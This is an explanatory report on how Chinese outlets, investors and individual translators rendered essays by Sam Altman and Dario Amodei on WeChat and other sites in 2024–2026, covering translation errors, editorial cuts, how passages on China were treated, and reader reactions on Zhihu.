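# Chinese WeChat translations of essays by Western AI lab leaders, 2024–2025

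## Who translated the essays, and how does WeChat carry them?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, first published their essays in English on their own websites. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. In 2024 and 2025, Chinese news outlets, investors and individual translators put the essays into Chinese, often within hours. They published the translations on WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China use, and on other sites that carry WeChat articles.

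There are seven essays, in order of publication:

- 23 September 2024: Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task, might be a few thousand days away.
- October 2024: Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what "powerful AI" could do for health, neuroscience, poverty, peace and governance, and work if all went well.
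- 5 January 2025: Altman's "Reflections" looked back on ChatGPT's first two years and on his sudden firing by OpenAI's board. He wrote that the company now knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that works at human level in many fields.
- January 2025: Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, defended American limits on chip sales to China after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones.
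- 9 February 2025: Altman's "Three Observations" set out how the cost, intelligence and economic value of AI move together.
- April 2025: Amodei's "The Urgency of Interpretability" is a short post on the study of what goes on inside AI models.
- 10 June 2025: Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" opened with the claim that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started, and forecast robots doing real-world tasks perhaps by 2027.

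Because of the time difference, a Chinese translation often carries the date after the essay's California date. Altman's blog stamps each post in universal time. "Reflections" went up at 01:37 on 6 January, which was the afternoon of 5 January in California and 9:37 in the morning in Beijing. "Three Observations" and "The Gentle Singularity" both appeared shortly after five in the morning, Beijing time, on the day after their California date, so a Chinese version dated 10 February or 11 June is a same-day translation. Amodei gives only months on his website. His DeepSeek essay was online by 29 January, when the programmer Willison (2025) linked to it in a post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

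Some terms recur in every Chinese version. Altman's "few thousand days" is a loose forecast. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It could run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

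The essays differ in how much they discuss China. Altman never names it in his three posts from 2025. He comes closest in a sentence in "Three Observations", where he warns that authoritarian governments will use AI for mass surveillance, and in "The Gentle Singularity", where he hopes that no single person, company or country will hold too much of the technology. Amodei's DeepSeek essay is about China throughout. He wants only the United States and its allies to have the most powerful models, and he describes DeepSeek's researchers as talented people "beholden to an authoritarian government" that has a record of human rights violations. His essay therefore presented translators with political difficulties that most of Altman's writing did not.

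### How a public account works

WeChat has more than 1.3 billion users, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Why every China watcher must be on WeChat*. Most of them use it for messages and everyday services, but the app also hosts many publications. These run as public accounts (公众号), also called Official Accounts, through which people, companies and state bodies publish articles to subscribers. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, from ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter on China and technology, compares the system to the newsletter platform Substack. Anyone can open an account. New articles appear in subscribers' feeds, and readers share them daily.

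The readership of these articles is harder to establish. Pandaily's *Livecast #1* puts it at about a third of WeChat users, compared with 11% who post to Moments, the feed of updates that a user's friends can see. Those figures date from around WeChat's tenth anniversary in early 2021, so they give only a rough sense of proportion.

Comments under WeChat articles are often restricted, which limits what anyone can later find out about a translation. If an article has no comments, its readers may have been uninterested or unable to reply. ChinaTalk considers these restrictions the main drawback of public accounts and directs readers who want discussion elsewhere, including to Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site where many engineers are active.

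Articles are also copied from WeChat to news portals, forums and shared documents, and each repost loses part of the original. In one fairly careful example, a user copied a piece by the translator 宝玉 (Baoyu) to a wiki on Feishu, an office-software platform. The copy keeps the link to the WeChat original, the author's name, the publication time and WeChat's location tag, "United States". It has no reader comments, and the wiki's timestamp shows that someone edited it a day after the article came out. With a less careful copy, a reader cannot tell who translated the essay or whether a missing paragraph was also missing on WeChat.

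### News desks, business media, investors and individuals

The accounts that put English-language writing on AI into Chinese differ in what they are for, and this affects what a reader gets.

Chinese AI news outlets routinely repackage foreign material. ChinaTalk describes the output of 新智元 (AI Era), which the researcher Yang Jing founded in 2015, as a mix of reworked stories from Western tech media, accessible explanations of new research and pieces for enthusiasts, with little original reporting. A new post by Altman suits this kind of account well because it is short, free to read and by a famous author. 机器之心 (Synced), also founded in 2015, stays closer to machine-learning research, while 量子位 (QbitAI) covers popular trends for a broad readership.

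Business media publish translations for a different readership. 36氪 (36Kr) is a business outlet that focuses heavily on technology. ChinaTalk compares it to TechCrunch and credits it with some of the best original Chinese reporting on technology as a business. It also runs translations, which its editors may shorten and preface with their own introductions. Not all such outlets use human translators. Cyzone, a startup news site, ran a Chinese text of "The Intelligence Age" in *Sam Altman最新雄文* and labeled it as translated by ChatGPT.

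An investment firm that publishes translations is also in the market the essays describe. The example most often named is Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽).

Individuals also translate, signing their work and building a following on it. One example is *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈* (宝玉, 2026), published in February. Its source is a podcast interview with Amodei, not one of his essays, so it is evidence only of how such a translator handles a long source. 宝玉 opens with the news that Amodei gives even odds that his "country of geniuses" will exist within one to three years, lists the main points, and then retells the conversation under numbered headings, with some direct quotations. A bracketed note explains who the computer scientist Rich Sutton is and what he argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson." The introduction also raises, without softening it, the question of whether China and the United States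 can each have their own country of geniuses.

The Chinese term for this kind of work is 编译, an edited translation that may cut, reorder, summarise or add to the original. Readers can tell that 宝玉's digest is a digest, but an edited translation that looks like a full one can mislead them.

### Overseas Unicorn and Shixiang

Overseas Unicorn belongs to Shixiang (拾象), an investment firm in Beijing. The fullest account of the firm is *Shixiang Capital*, a profile in the database of another investor, F4 Fund, which was last updated in September 2026. The profile draws on public reporting and Shixiang's website. It is inconsistent about the size of Shixiang's investments, giving a range and then stating that the firm does not publish one. The basic facts are probably sound, but the sums of money are best read as approximate.

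Li Guangmi joined the technology team of Sequoia China, a large venture capital firm, after graduating in 2015, and founded Shixiang in late 2019. Shixiang buys shares in large technology companies rather than young startups, either in funding rounds or from existing shareholders. Its money comes from Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs who want to own part of the global industry. It has between 11 and 50 employees, with offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong and some presence in Silicon Valley. According to F4 Fund, Shixiang manages $1.5 billion in assets.

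Shixiang calls its model "research first" and publishes the research on Overseas Unicorn. Over several years the account has published nearly 200 long reports and a podcast. A typical article is a study of a company or a market, or the quarterly review of the race towards AGI, which Li writes with Zhong Kaiqi, the firm's head of AI research. The August 2025 review compared the paths different labs were taking and included a model portfolio of AGI companies. Shixiang regards progress in AI as the most important variable in the present technology cycle and lists AGI labs among its four themes, so an essay by Altman or Amodei is close to a primary source on the firm's own investments.

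No source confirms that Shixiang owns part of the labs whose leaders it translates. F4 Fund's profile lists no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI. F4 Fund notes that Li has discussed Anthropic as part of a model portfolio, but treats this as commentary. Shixiang could still own a stake in either lab, since it reportedly holds shares in more than 20 private companies and the profile names only four: ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and DeepSeek.

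The DeepSeek stake bears most directly on the essays. In mid-2026 Shixiang, which owns Overseas Unicorn, reportedly invested 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million) in DeepSeek, the company Amodei had written about in January 2025. Because this was DeepSeek's first round of outside funding and came well over a year after the essay, the investment cannot have been a motive for anything Overseas Unicorn published at the time.

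Despite its reputation, Overseas Unicorn does not appear in ChinaTalk's English-language guide to AI accounts on WeChat. The guide also leaves out 宝玉 and has no accounts that investment firms run to publish their research. ChinaTalk calls the guide a work in progress and asks readers for additions, so the omission is weak evidence about Overseas Unicorn's standing among Chinese readers.

### What 36Kr removed from one article

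Authors rarely read Chinese translations of their own work and publish a list of what was cut. Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, did so after 36Kr ran a heavily shortened translation of her ChinaTalk article. Qian does not run an AI lab and her article was about chatbot companions, so the case shows that such cuts occur, but not how often, or whether Altman's and Amodei's essays were cut in the same way.

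Qian's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* compares the two countries' markets for romantic chatbots. It begins with their regulators. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots out of concern for children. Four days later China published a safety framework that listed addiction to humanlike chatbots as a risk, followed by challenges to the social order, including views on childbirth. 36Kr replaced this comparison of regulators with its own introduction.

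The translators also cut Qian's main political argument, that the Chinese government has a further reason to regulate AI boyfriends because it is worried about the birth rate. She had added that the government earlier coined the phrase "leftover women" to push educated single women into marriage. The Chinese version still mentions the stigma of "leftover women", but, as she puts it in ChinaTalk's guide, the translators "erased who created it". They also removed her discussion of Talkie, a Chinese companion app that temporarily disappeared from the American app store, and of why the US government might see it as a security threat. They kept little more than the main claim from her account of how the apps make money from sexual content.

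Qian guesses at two motives for the cuts: some of the material was politically sensitive, and the translator may have thought the article too long. Both are plausible for most of the list. Any editor trying to save space would cut whole sections first, and the sexual detail would be awkward in a country that, as her article notes, bans pornography even for adults. Length is a harder explanation to accept for the treatment of "leftover women", because the translation kept the topic and removed only the government's part in it.

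In the smallest change, 36Kr's translator replaced the firewall (防火墙) with the Great Wall (长城). Qian's English text turns to the Chinese market with the words "On the other side of the Great Firewall", the usual name for the system the state uses to block foreign websites. The change saved only one character, so length doesn't explain it. The translated sentence still refers to China but no longer mentions censorship.

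## How were Sam Altman's posts translated and introduced?

At least four Chinese versions of Altman's posts name a translator, in each case an AI product (ChatGPT, Doubao, DeepSeek-V3 or Perplexity). News sites then added headlines, summaries and introductions, which often made Altman's forecasts sound more certain than they did in his posts. "The Intelligence Age" allows the closest comparison, because two Chinese sites published complete translations on the same day with the English underneath.

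### What Altman argued

Altman credits AI's progress to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. He says it worked, it improved predictably as the systems grew, and developers gave it more and more resources. He also says it can learn the rules behind any kind of data, and that it gets better at helping people with hard problems as computing power and data increase. He forecasts superintelligence in "a few thousand days" and adds that it may take longer, but gives no calculation for the forecast.

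Altman writes that computing power has to become cheap and abundant, which will take a lot of energy and chips. Otherwise, he warns, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. He expects significant changes in the labor market within a few years, both good and bad, but thinks most jobs will change more slowly than people expect.

### Two Chinese versions from September 2024

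The startup news site Cyzone said the essay had come out early that morning, which dates Cyzone's version to 24 September, Beijing time. Tencent News' *奥特曼发文谈智能时代* ("Altman writes about the Intelligence Age") gives the same date. Neither text names or links to a WeChat account, so neither can be traced to a WeChat original.

| | Cyzone | Tencent News |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Altman's great new essay: the AI singularity is close at hand, get ready for the "Intelligence Age" | Altman writes about the Intelligence Age: we may have super AI "within a few thousand days" |
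| Added before the text | An opening line on economic gains and five key points | Five highlights by Tencent's language model Hunyuan and a short introduction |
| Named translator | ChatGPT | None |
| "A few thousand days" | "Within a few thousand days" (几千天内) | The same, but "within the next decade" in the introduction |
| Warning on jobs | In the full text only | In the introduction and the full text |
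| Warning on scarce computing | In the full text only | In the full text only, and softened |

Cyzone added the word "singularity", which Altman did not use in this essay. Fortune China (2026) explains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the term for the point where machine intelligence overtakes humans and people can no longer predict where technology will go. Altman expected even the most astounding achievements to come "incrementally".

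Cyzone's opening line may not come from Altman either. It forecasts huge economic gains from AI, a phrase he never used. The Decoder's English-language news report, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*, opens with the same forecast and, like Cyzone, puts the time span in quotation marks. Cyzone's editor may have translated that sentence, or both sites may have used a third text. Cyzone's five points are mild for an article with such a headline. They cover growing human abilities, AI as a tool, shared prosperity, deep learning and the need to manage risks, but leave out superintelligence, so a reader who stopped there would not have known what the headline referred to.

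Tencent's headline is more accurate, keeping both Altman's "may" and his number of days. The introduction, however, mistakenly presents his forecast as a prediction that superintelligent AI may appear within the next decade. That would be right if "a few thousand days" meant 3,000, which is 8.2 years and ends in December 2032. But 4,000 days is 11 years, and 5,000 is 13.7, ending in June 2038. The introduction also omits Altman's remark that it may take longer.

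The second of Hunyuan's five highlights at the top of the page repeats the mistake. It joins two passages of the introduction word for word, so "within the next decade" appears as Altman's own opinion, next to "within a few thousand days". Hunyuan evidently summarized the introduction along with the essay. The third and fifth highlights make the same point about maximizing benefits and minimizing harms, and none of the five mentions jobs or computing power. Tencent labels the highlights as machine-generated and "for reference only".

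### Errors in the full translations

Both full translations are mostly sound, and each has errors the other avoids. Altman wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", but in ChatGPT's translation it became "more predictable" (更可预测) with scale. This loses a central step in the argument, because predictable improvement gives developers a reason to keep spending. Cyzone printed the English phrase in brackets right after it, so anyone who reads English could catch the error.

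Tencent translated that sentence correctly. It also changed "three words" to "six characters" in Altman's line "In three words: deep learning worked", to match the length of the Chinese phrase. But it translated Altman's statement that the change "won't happen all at once" as "won't happen soon" (不会很快发生), which conflicts with the second half of the same sentence, where people will soon be working with AI. The translation also repeats a phrase within one sentence and omits the verb "solve" from another.

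Both versions stretch the time span at the start of the essay by translating Altman's "next couple of decades" as 几十年, "several decades". They also change "in a few thousand days" to "within a few thousand days", which sounds more like a deadline, although both keep his caveat that it may take longer.

Both full translations keep Altman's warnings. In the ChatGPT version, AI is still a resource that people fight wars over, while in Tencent's a shortage "may trigger wars". Both also keep the good and bad effects on jobs and the reassurance that most work will change slowly. Tencent's introduction quotes the line about significant changes in the labor market without that reassurance, and drops the word "may" that its translation includes. Neither site mentions scarce computing before the full text, although Altman is most specific about what needs to be built in that part of the essay.

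Fortune's Chinese site took longer and published less of the essay. On 27 September, three days after the English version, it carried a news report by Morris (2024), *山姆·奥特曼:有可能在几千天内实现超级智能*. The Chinese version keeps Morris's conversion of days into years and his conclusion that Altman was not predicting a change in the near term, a caution missing from Tencent's introduction. But it mistranslates Altman's "abundant energy" as 充沛的精力, which means a person's vitality. Cyzone and Tencent both used 能源, the word for energy as a resource, which fits an essay about chips and power supply. Fortune China still credits people for its translations; an article from July 2026 names Liu Jinlong as translator and Wang Hao as reviser.

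### "Reflections" in January 2025

Altman's "Reflections" was presented in the same way. An account called 未来图灵 ("Future Turing") published a Chinese translation on the finance pages of the portal Sina at 18:07 on 6 January, and gave the same date for Altman's post. A closing note credits the translation to Doubao, an AI assistant from ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

未来图灵's *OpenAI奥特曼:2025首批AI智能体将“进军”劳动力市场* (2025) says in its headline that the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will "march into" the labor market in 2025. Altman had written that "we may see" the first of them "join the workforce" that year. Doubao's translation, further down the same page, keeps both the "may" and the "join". The introduction also describes Altman as growing into a better and more mature leader, but he wrote only that he would like to believe this.

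Doubao's translation also contains mistakes. Altman wrote that at OpenAI "numbers go up by orders of magnitude every few months", without specifying which numbers. Doubao added 人员数量, the number of staff, which would mean that OpenAI's workforce grows at least tenfold every few months. It translated his sentence "With superintelligence, we can do anything else" as a stock phrase for being all-powerful (无所不能). It also omitted his long footnote thanking the investor Ron Conway and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, for their help after the board fired him.

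Tencent News' *奥特曼反思来了* ("Altman's reflections are here") includes the footnote and names no translator. The site published it in a hurry, with the Chinese word for "begin" in the middle of the name OpenAI in the headline. Hunyuan again supplied five highlights, which are less accurate than the translation below them. They render AGI as simply "artificial intelligence" and seem to include Conway and Chesky in Altman's team. They also describe OpenAI as facing the challenge of applying superintelligence in the real world, though Altman wrote only that the company was beginning to aim for it.

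Both versions of "Reflections" alternate English and Chinese paragraph by paragraph. In September, Cyzone and Tencent had put the whole English text at the end. The alternating layout lets readers check a doubtful sentence against the English paragraph just above it.

### "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025

Two individuals posted Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) outside WeChat, in the same bilingual layout and without a summary or dramatic headline. On 11 June a user called douglarek put it on GitHub, a site for programmers, with a note that DeepSeek-V3 had translated it. A user called Seasu published it in traditional characters on the Taiwanese writing platform vocus, credited the AI search tool Perplexity, and advised readers to go back to the English whenever the Chinese seemed odd.

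The advice would also have helped with the DeepSeek version. Altman wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival" of agents that can do real cognitive work. DeepSeek translated this in the future tense (将迎来), which turned something he presented as fact into a prediction, like those for 2026 and 2027 that follow it.

DeepSeek's translation also reversed the meaning of another sentence. Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at modern work and calling it "fake jobs". He hopes that people today would think the same of jobs a thousand years from now, because that would mean life had become much richer again. In the Chinese version, people a thousand years from now look back at today's jobs and find them fake.

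AI safety terms also caused problems in translation. "Misalignment" means an AI system pursues something other than what people want from it. Altman warns that even a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system. DeepSeek translated the word as 偏差, a general word for deviation or error. Later in the essay it used the standard term for alignment, 对齐, so a Chinese reader could easily miss that the two passages concern the same problem. Douglarek seems to have noticed, and added a footnote linking to the Chinese Wikipedia article on AI alignment. Near the end, "collective alignment" became "collective consensus" (集体共识), without a footnote.

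DeepSeek did keep Altman's hope that superintelligence will be widely shared, including his mention of countries.

### Claude as translator in 2026

By June 2026 the same method had been used on a much longer text, the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, which 53AI, a Chinese site that invites visitors to add a consultant on WeChat, reposted. *When AI builds itself* discusses what Anthropic's models can do and the prospect of AI systems taking over the work of developing AI. The Chinese now comes first, with the English below each paragraph, and Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, is credited as the translator.

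Claude's Chinese translation is fluent and handles qualifications well. The Institute reports that a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The translation keeps this caveat in full, but the unsigned reader's guide above it gives the eightfold figure without it. The guide says the world "perhaps" needs a way to coordinate a slowdown or pause in AI development. 53AI's own three-point summary, at the top of the page, drops the "perhaps" and calls global coordination a necessity.

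## How were Dario Amodei's essays translated, and what became of the passages on China?

At least one Chinese translator of "Machines of Loving Grace" kept its politically awkward phrases in the section on poverty and economic development, the part of the translation that could be checked. It appeared in a bilingual series on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The essay's next section contains Amodei's plan for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. No Chinese text of that section was available for comparison, nor was a Chinese version of "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" or Overseas Unicorn's version of "Machines of Loving Grace", so it is unclear what became of his main passages on China.

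### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei announced the essay on 11 October 2024. It is about 15,000 words long, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. That is many times longer than Altman's posts, which is probably why the CSDN translator published it in installments.

Amodei thinks powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He sets the timing aside and asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrives. The system he describes can use everything a person can use at a computer, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The millions of copies in his "country of geniuses" could work on separate tasks or together, as colleagues do.

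To estimate what such a country could achieve, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. Extra intelligence helps only where a lack of intelligence is holding people back, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five other limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He therefore rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

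Amodei expects the largest gains in biology. He argues that much of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them.

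Amodei's forecast depends heavily on that tenfold guess. If slow experiments hold biology back more than a shortage of talent does, the gains would be smaller. He admits that he used no rigorous method to compile his list of results, which includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience, where he expects cures for most mental illness. He is less confident about poverty, since an economy depends on how people and governments behave. On work, he thinks people can find meaning in relationships and in difficult projects even if an AI could do the projects better. He worries more about how people will earn a living. He expects AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economy no longer makes sense, and he suspects a universal basic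 income would be only a small part of the answer.

### The entente strategy

The fourth of Amodei's five areas, peace and governance, is much less hopeful. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy in the way he expects it to favor health. In a conflict it can help either side, and it is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. His answer is the "entente strategy", which has several steps:

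1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only for a time. It secures its own supply chain, builds quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
2. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
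4. The worst adversaries become isolated, until their best option is to accept the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies".

If it works, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

Amodei names China only twice in the essay. In the section on poverty, he uses its income per person as a benchmark for African growth. Near the start of the section on governance, he recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer. He writes that this "very much didn't happen" and that the world now seems headed for a second Cold War. After that, he refers to autocracies, authoritarians and adversaries without naming a country. An editor could remove China from the governance section by cutting one sentence and leave his strategy intact.

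A Chinese publisher would probably have more trouble with what follows. Amodei wants democracies to provide information and AI services that autocracies "lack the technical ability to block or monitor". He also imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. The AI would help dissidents organize, and dictators couldn't censor it. These sentences describe how to defeat the kind of censorship that every publisher in China works under, though they don't mention the country.

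English-language readers took the strategy to be aimed at China. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, applies it to the country step by step. China would receive the benefits of AI only if it ended its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI could then defeat Chinese censorship and help citizens build a movement for democratic reform. Amodei names none of those places, so the territorial conditions are the article's addition, but the part about censorship is close to what he wrote. The physicist Max Tegmark, who argued that the strategy would harm American security, reported that some people discussing it privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

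The name of the strategy is also difficult to translate. Amodei took "entente" from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organization. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, later criticized him for using it, suggesting that people who knew their history might shudder at the word. The Entente powers of the First World War are called 协约国 in Chinese, so using 协约 for Amodei's coalition keeps the association with that war, which would be lost with 联盟, an ordinary word for an alliance.

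### Translating "loving grace"

Amodei's title comes from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", in which people live at peace in nature while computers look after them. He links to the poem in his first footnote but does not discuss it. North (2025), in an English commentary on the essay, places Brautigan among San Francisco's hippies and computer enthusiasts and notes that their dream "turned rather sour". Readers who know the poem may therefore find some irony in the title, whether or not Amodei intended it.

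"Grace" is the hardest word in the title to translate. It can mean elegance, but in Christianity it is the love God gives to people who have done nothing to earn it. The poem uses the second sense, with machines in the role of God.

*Reading Notes*, a Chinese blog post from early 2026, translates the title as 充满爱的机器, "machines full of love". This sounds natural and friendly, but it drops "grace". The more literal 慈爱恩典的机器 would keep both "loving" and "grace", but it would sound plainly religious, because Chinese Bibles use 慈爱 for God's loving-kindness and 恩典 for grace. That suits Brautigan's poem better than the essay, because Amodei writes near the beginning that it is dangerous to see "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms".

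Other translators may have used words closer to "mercy" in the title. The English edition of a 2026 article by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn seems to have been translated back from Chinese. It calls the essay "Machines of Loving Grace", "Merciful Machines" and "The Compassionate Machine", so a reader could easily take it for three different works.

The CSDN translator avoided translating the main title by using only the subtitle, "How AI Could Transform the World for the Better", which became 人工智能如何让世界变得更美好, "how AI makes the world better". *Reading Notes* has almost the same subtitle, and both leave out "could". The word matters because Amodei is describing what might happen if everything goes right.

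### What CSDN kept and what it changed

The fifth installment of the series, *人工智能如何让世界变得更美好五*, covers all of Amodei's section on poverty, with each English paragraph followed by its Chinese translation. It names no translator. One early paragraph looks like machine translation pasted in line by line, with sentences that break off halfway and stray words between them. The English has "downpayment" where Amodei's website now has "down payment", so the translator probably copied the essay before Amodei corrected the spelling.

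All of Amodei's paragraphs are there, including the one on corruption in government. These are the phrases with the most political weight:

| Amodei's English | Chinese on CSDN | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "undermine democracy" | 破坏民主 | Kept |
| "current per-capita GDP of China" | 中国目前的人均 GDP | Kept |
| "socialist calculation problem" | 社会主义计算问题 | Kept, without the footnote |
| "more responsive to their citizens" | 对其公民的响应更快 | Kept, as "respond faster" |
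| "I expect citizens to demand access" | 我希望公民能够要求获得 | "I hope citizens can demand" |
| "political advocacy" | 政治宣传 | A term that can also mean propaganda |

Amodei doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of whether central planners can run an economy without market prices. Even if AI could, he doesn't think governments should hand it their economic policy. The Chinese translation includes both opinions but not his footnote, although the footnote's number is still in the text. In the footnote, he says that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagreed with him, arguing that companies such as Walmart may now know enough about consumers to outdo a decentralized market.

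The last two changes in the table look accidental, though they do soften or blur a political point. "Expect" can express a prediction or a wish, and the translator chose the wrong meaning. A censor worried about citizens making demands would hardly have kept the same sentence's claim that political institutions in rich countries respond better to their people.

Most of the other errors are not political. Amodei explains that wiping out the mosquitoes that carry malaria would be simpler than treating millions of people one by one. In the Chinese, the alternative is to treat millions of mosquitoes. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, with 10 points coming from better economic decisions made with AI and 10 from the spread of new technology. The translator left out "each", so the two causes together account for only 10 of the 20 points. Amodei also hopes to make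 at least a down payment on the promise of dignity and equality for everyone, but in the Chinese, people fulfill that promise.

The translator also kept Amodei's remark that he will return to the threat to democracy in the next section, on governance. This doesn't show how the translator handled that section. The translation appeared on CSDN, and a WeChat publisher might have made different choices.

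*Reading Notes* provides no evidence on this point. It lists the five areas, including peace and governance (和平与治理), but discusses none of them. The post ends after Amodei's account of what limits AI.

### Chips and "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"

"Machines of Loving Grace" presents keeping chips from adversaries as one part of a larger plan and does not name the adversaries. Three months later, in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", Amodei argued for keeping chips from China.

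DeepSeek's new models seemed to have cost much less than their American rivals, but Amodei disagreed with those who took this as proof that export controls had failed. He argued that the cost of reaching any given level of AI falls every year and that companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so the number of chips still matters. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while.

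A translator would have to cut more than one sentence to remove the discussion of China from this essay. They could publish only the technical half, on costs and what DeepSeek's engineers had achieved, which many Chinese programmers would find interesting on its own. The clearest test of any Chinese version is therefore whether it includes Amodei's argument for keeping the chips from China and his description of DeepSeek as answerable to an authoritarian government.

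In a *ChinaTalk* interview with Jordan Schneider (2025), published by the website Lawfare on 5 February, Amodei discussed how the United States should update its export controls after DeepSeek's R1 model. Schneider also asked whether such controls conflict with the belief that AI will benefit humanity broadly, a fair question given Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace". ChinaTalk's list of topics for the interview includes a message from Amodei to Chinese engineers and to DeepSeek.

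A later Chinese article, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), covers "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei's long essay on the dangers of AI, published in January 2026. Its headline is far more alarming than CSDN's promise of a better world. The introduction says that Amodei wants strict controls on chip exports and considers them simple and extremely effective, and it lists "AI authoritarianism" among the risks he discusses. But it presents the controls as a way to prevent the misuse of AI and never mentions China, the country they are meant to keep the chips from.

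## How did Chinese tech readers respond?

The most direct evidence is a Zhihu question about "Machines of Loving Grace". Five answers survive in a copy on another forum, and three of the five respondents suspected that Amodei wrote the essay partly to raise money or gain a following. Other responses appeared on readers' blogs, in Chinese commentary on Anthropic and, in August 2026, on a WeChat account tied to China's state broadcaster.

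### Five answers from Zhihu

A forum user posted the copy on 27 January 2025 under the Zhihu question's title, *如何看待Dario Amodei最新文章Machines ofLoving Grace?* (2025), which asks what people think of Amodei's latest essay. The copy links to the original but omits the writers' names, the dates of their answers and the votes they received, so readers can't tell how many people agreed with each answer. None of the answers mentions DeepSeek or the essay on export controls that Amodei published that month.

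The five probably read Amodei in English. One wrote the whole answer in English, another cited an English article that Amodei links to, and none mentions a Chinese translation. Their answers therefore give little idea of how the essay came across to people who read it in Chinese on WeChat. The question does, however, give the essay a Chinese title, 慈爱恩典的机器, which is the literal and rather religious version.

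### A prediction built on a prediction

A self-described fan of Amodei, who had read the essay twice and listened to a recording of it, advised others to skip it. The fan called it "a prediction based on a prediction" (基于预测的预测), because Amodei assumes that powerful AI exists and then works out what would follow. The fan wanted to know how anyone would build such a system, and thought most people online did too. The fan considered only Amodei's optimism about 2026 worth keeping.

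The fan is right that Amodei sets the question of timing aside, which makes 2026 an odd detail to keep. Amodei doesn't argue for the date in the essay, and he adds that powerful AI could take much longer. Another reader in the Zhihu thread went further, writing that Amodei was "certain" (确信) of 2026 and giving that reading a score of 0.99. Both readers left out his caveat, much as Chinese editors left out some of Altman's.

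The fan also compared the two men's forecasts and found Amodei's more aggressive. The fan took Altman's "few thousand days" to mean three years or more, but three years is only about one thousand days. Correcting this widens the gap between the forecasts, although 2026 was only the earliest date Amodei thought possible. The fan trusted neither forecast, arguing that nobody can predict what a model will do before training it.

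The reader who answered in English agreed with much of the essay but expected a singularity. In this reader's account, AI brings breakthroughs in nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces, which make people more intelligent. Those people then build better hardware for training AI, and the cycle speeds up. Amodei would presumably reply that factories and experiments take time however intelligent the people running them are, and the reader doesn't explain why those limits would stop applying.

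### Fundraiser or prophet?

The reader who gave the 0.99 also scored Amodei's possible motives, giving 0.5 to drumming up interest in Anthropic's next funding round and 0.4 to building personal influence through religious-sounding essays. The reader labels the scores 隶属度, "degree of membership", a term from fuzzy logic for how far something belongs to a category. The answer doesn't explain how the reader arrived at them, so they are best treated as guesses.

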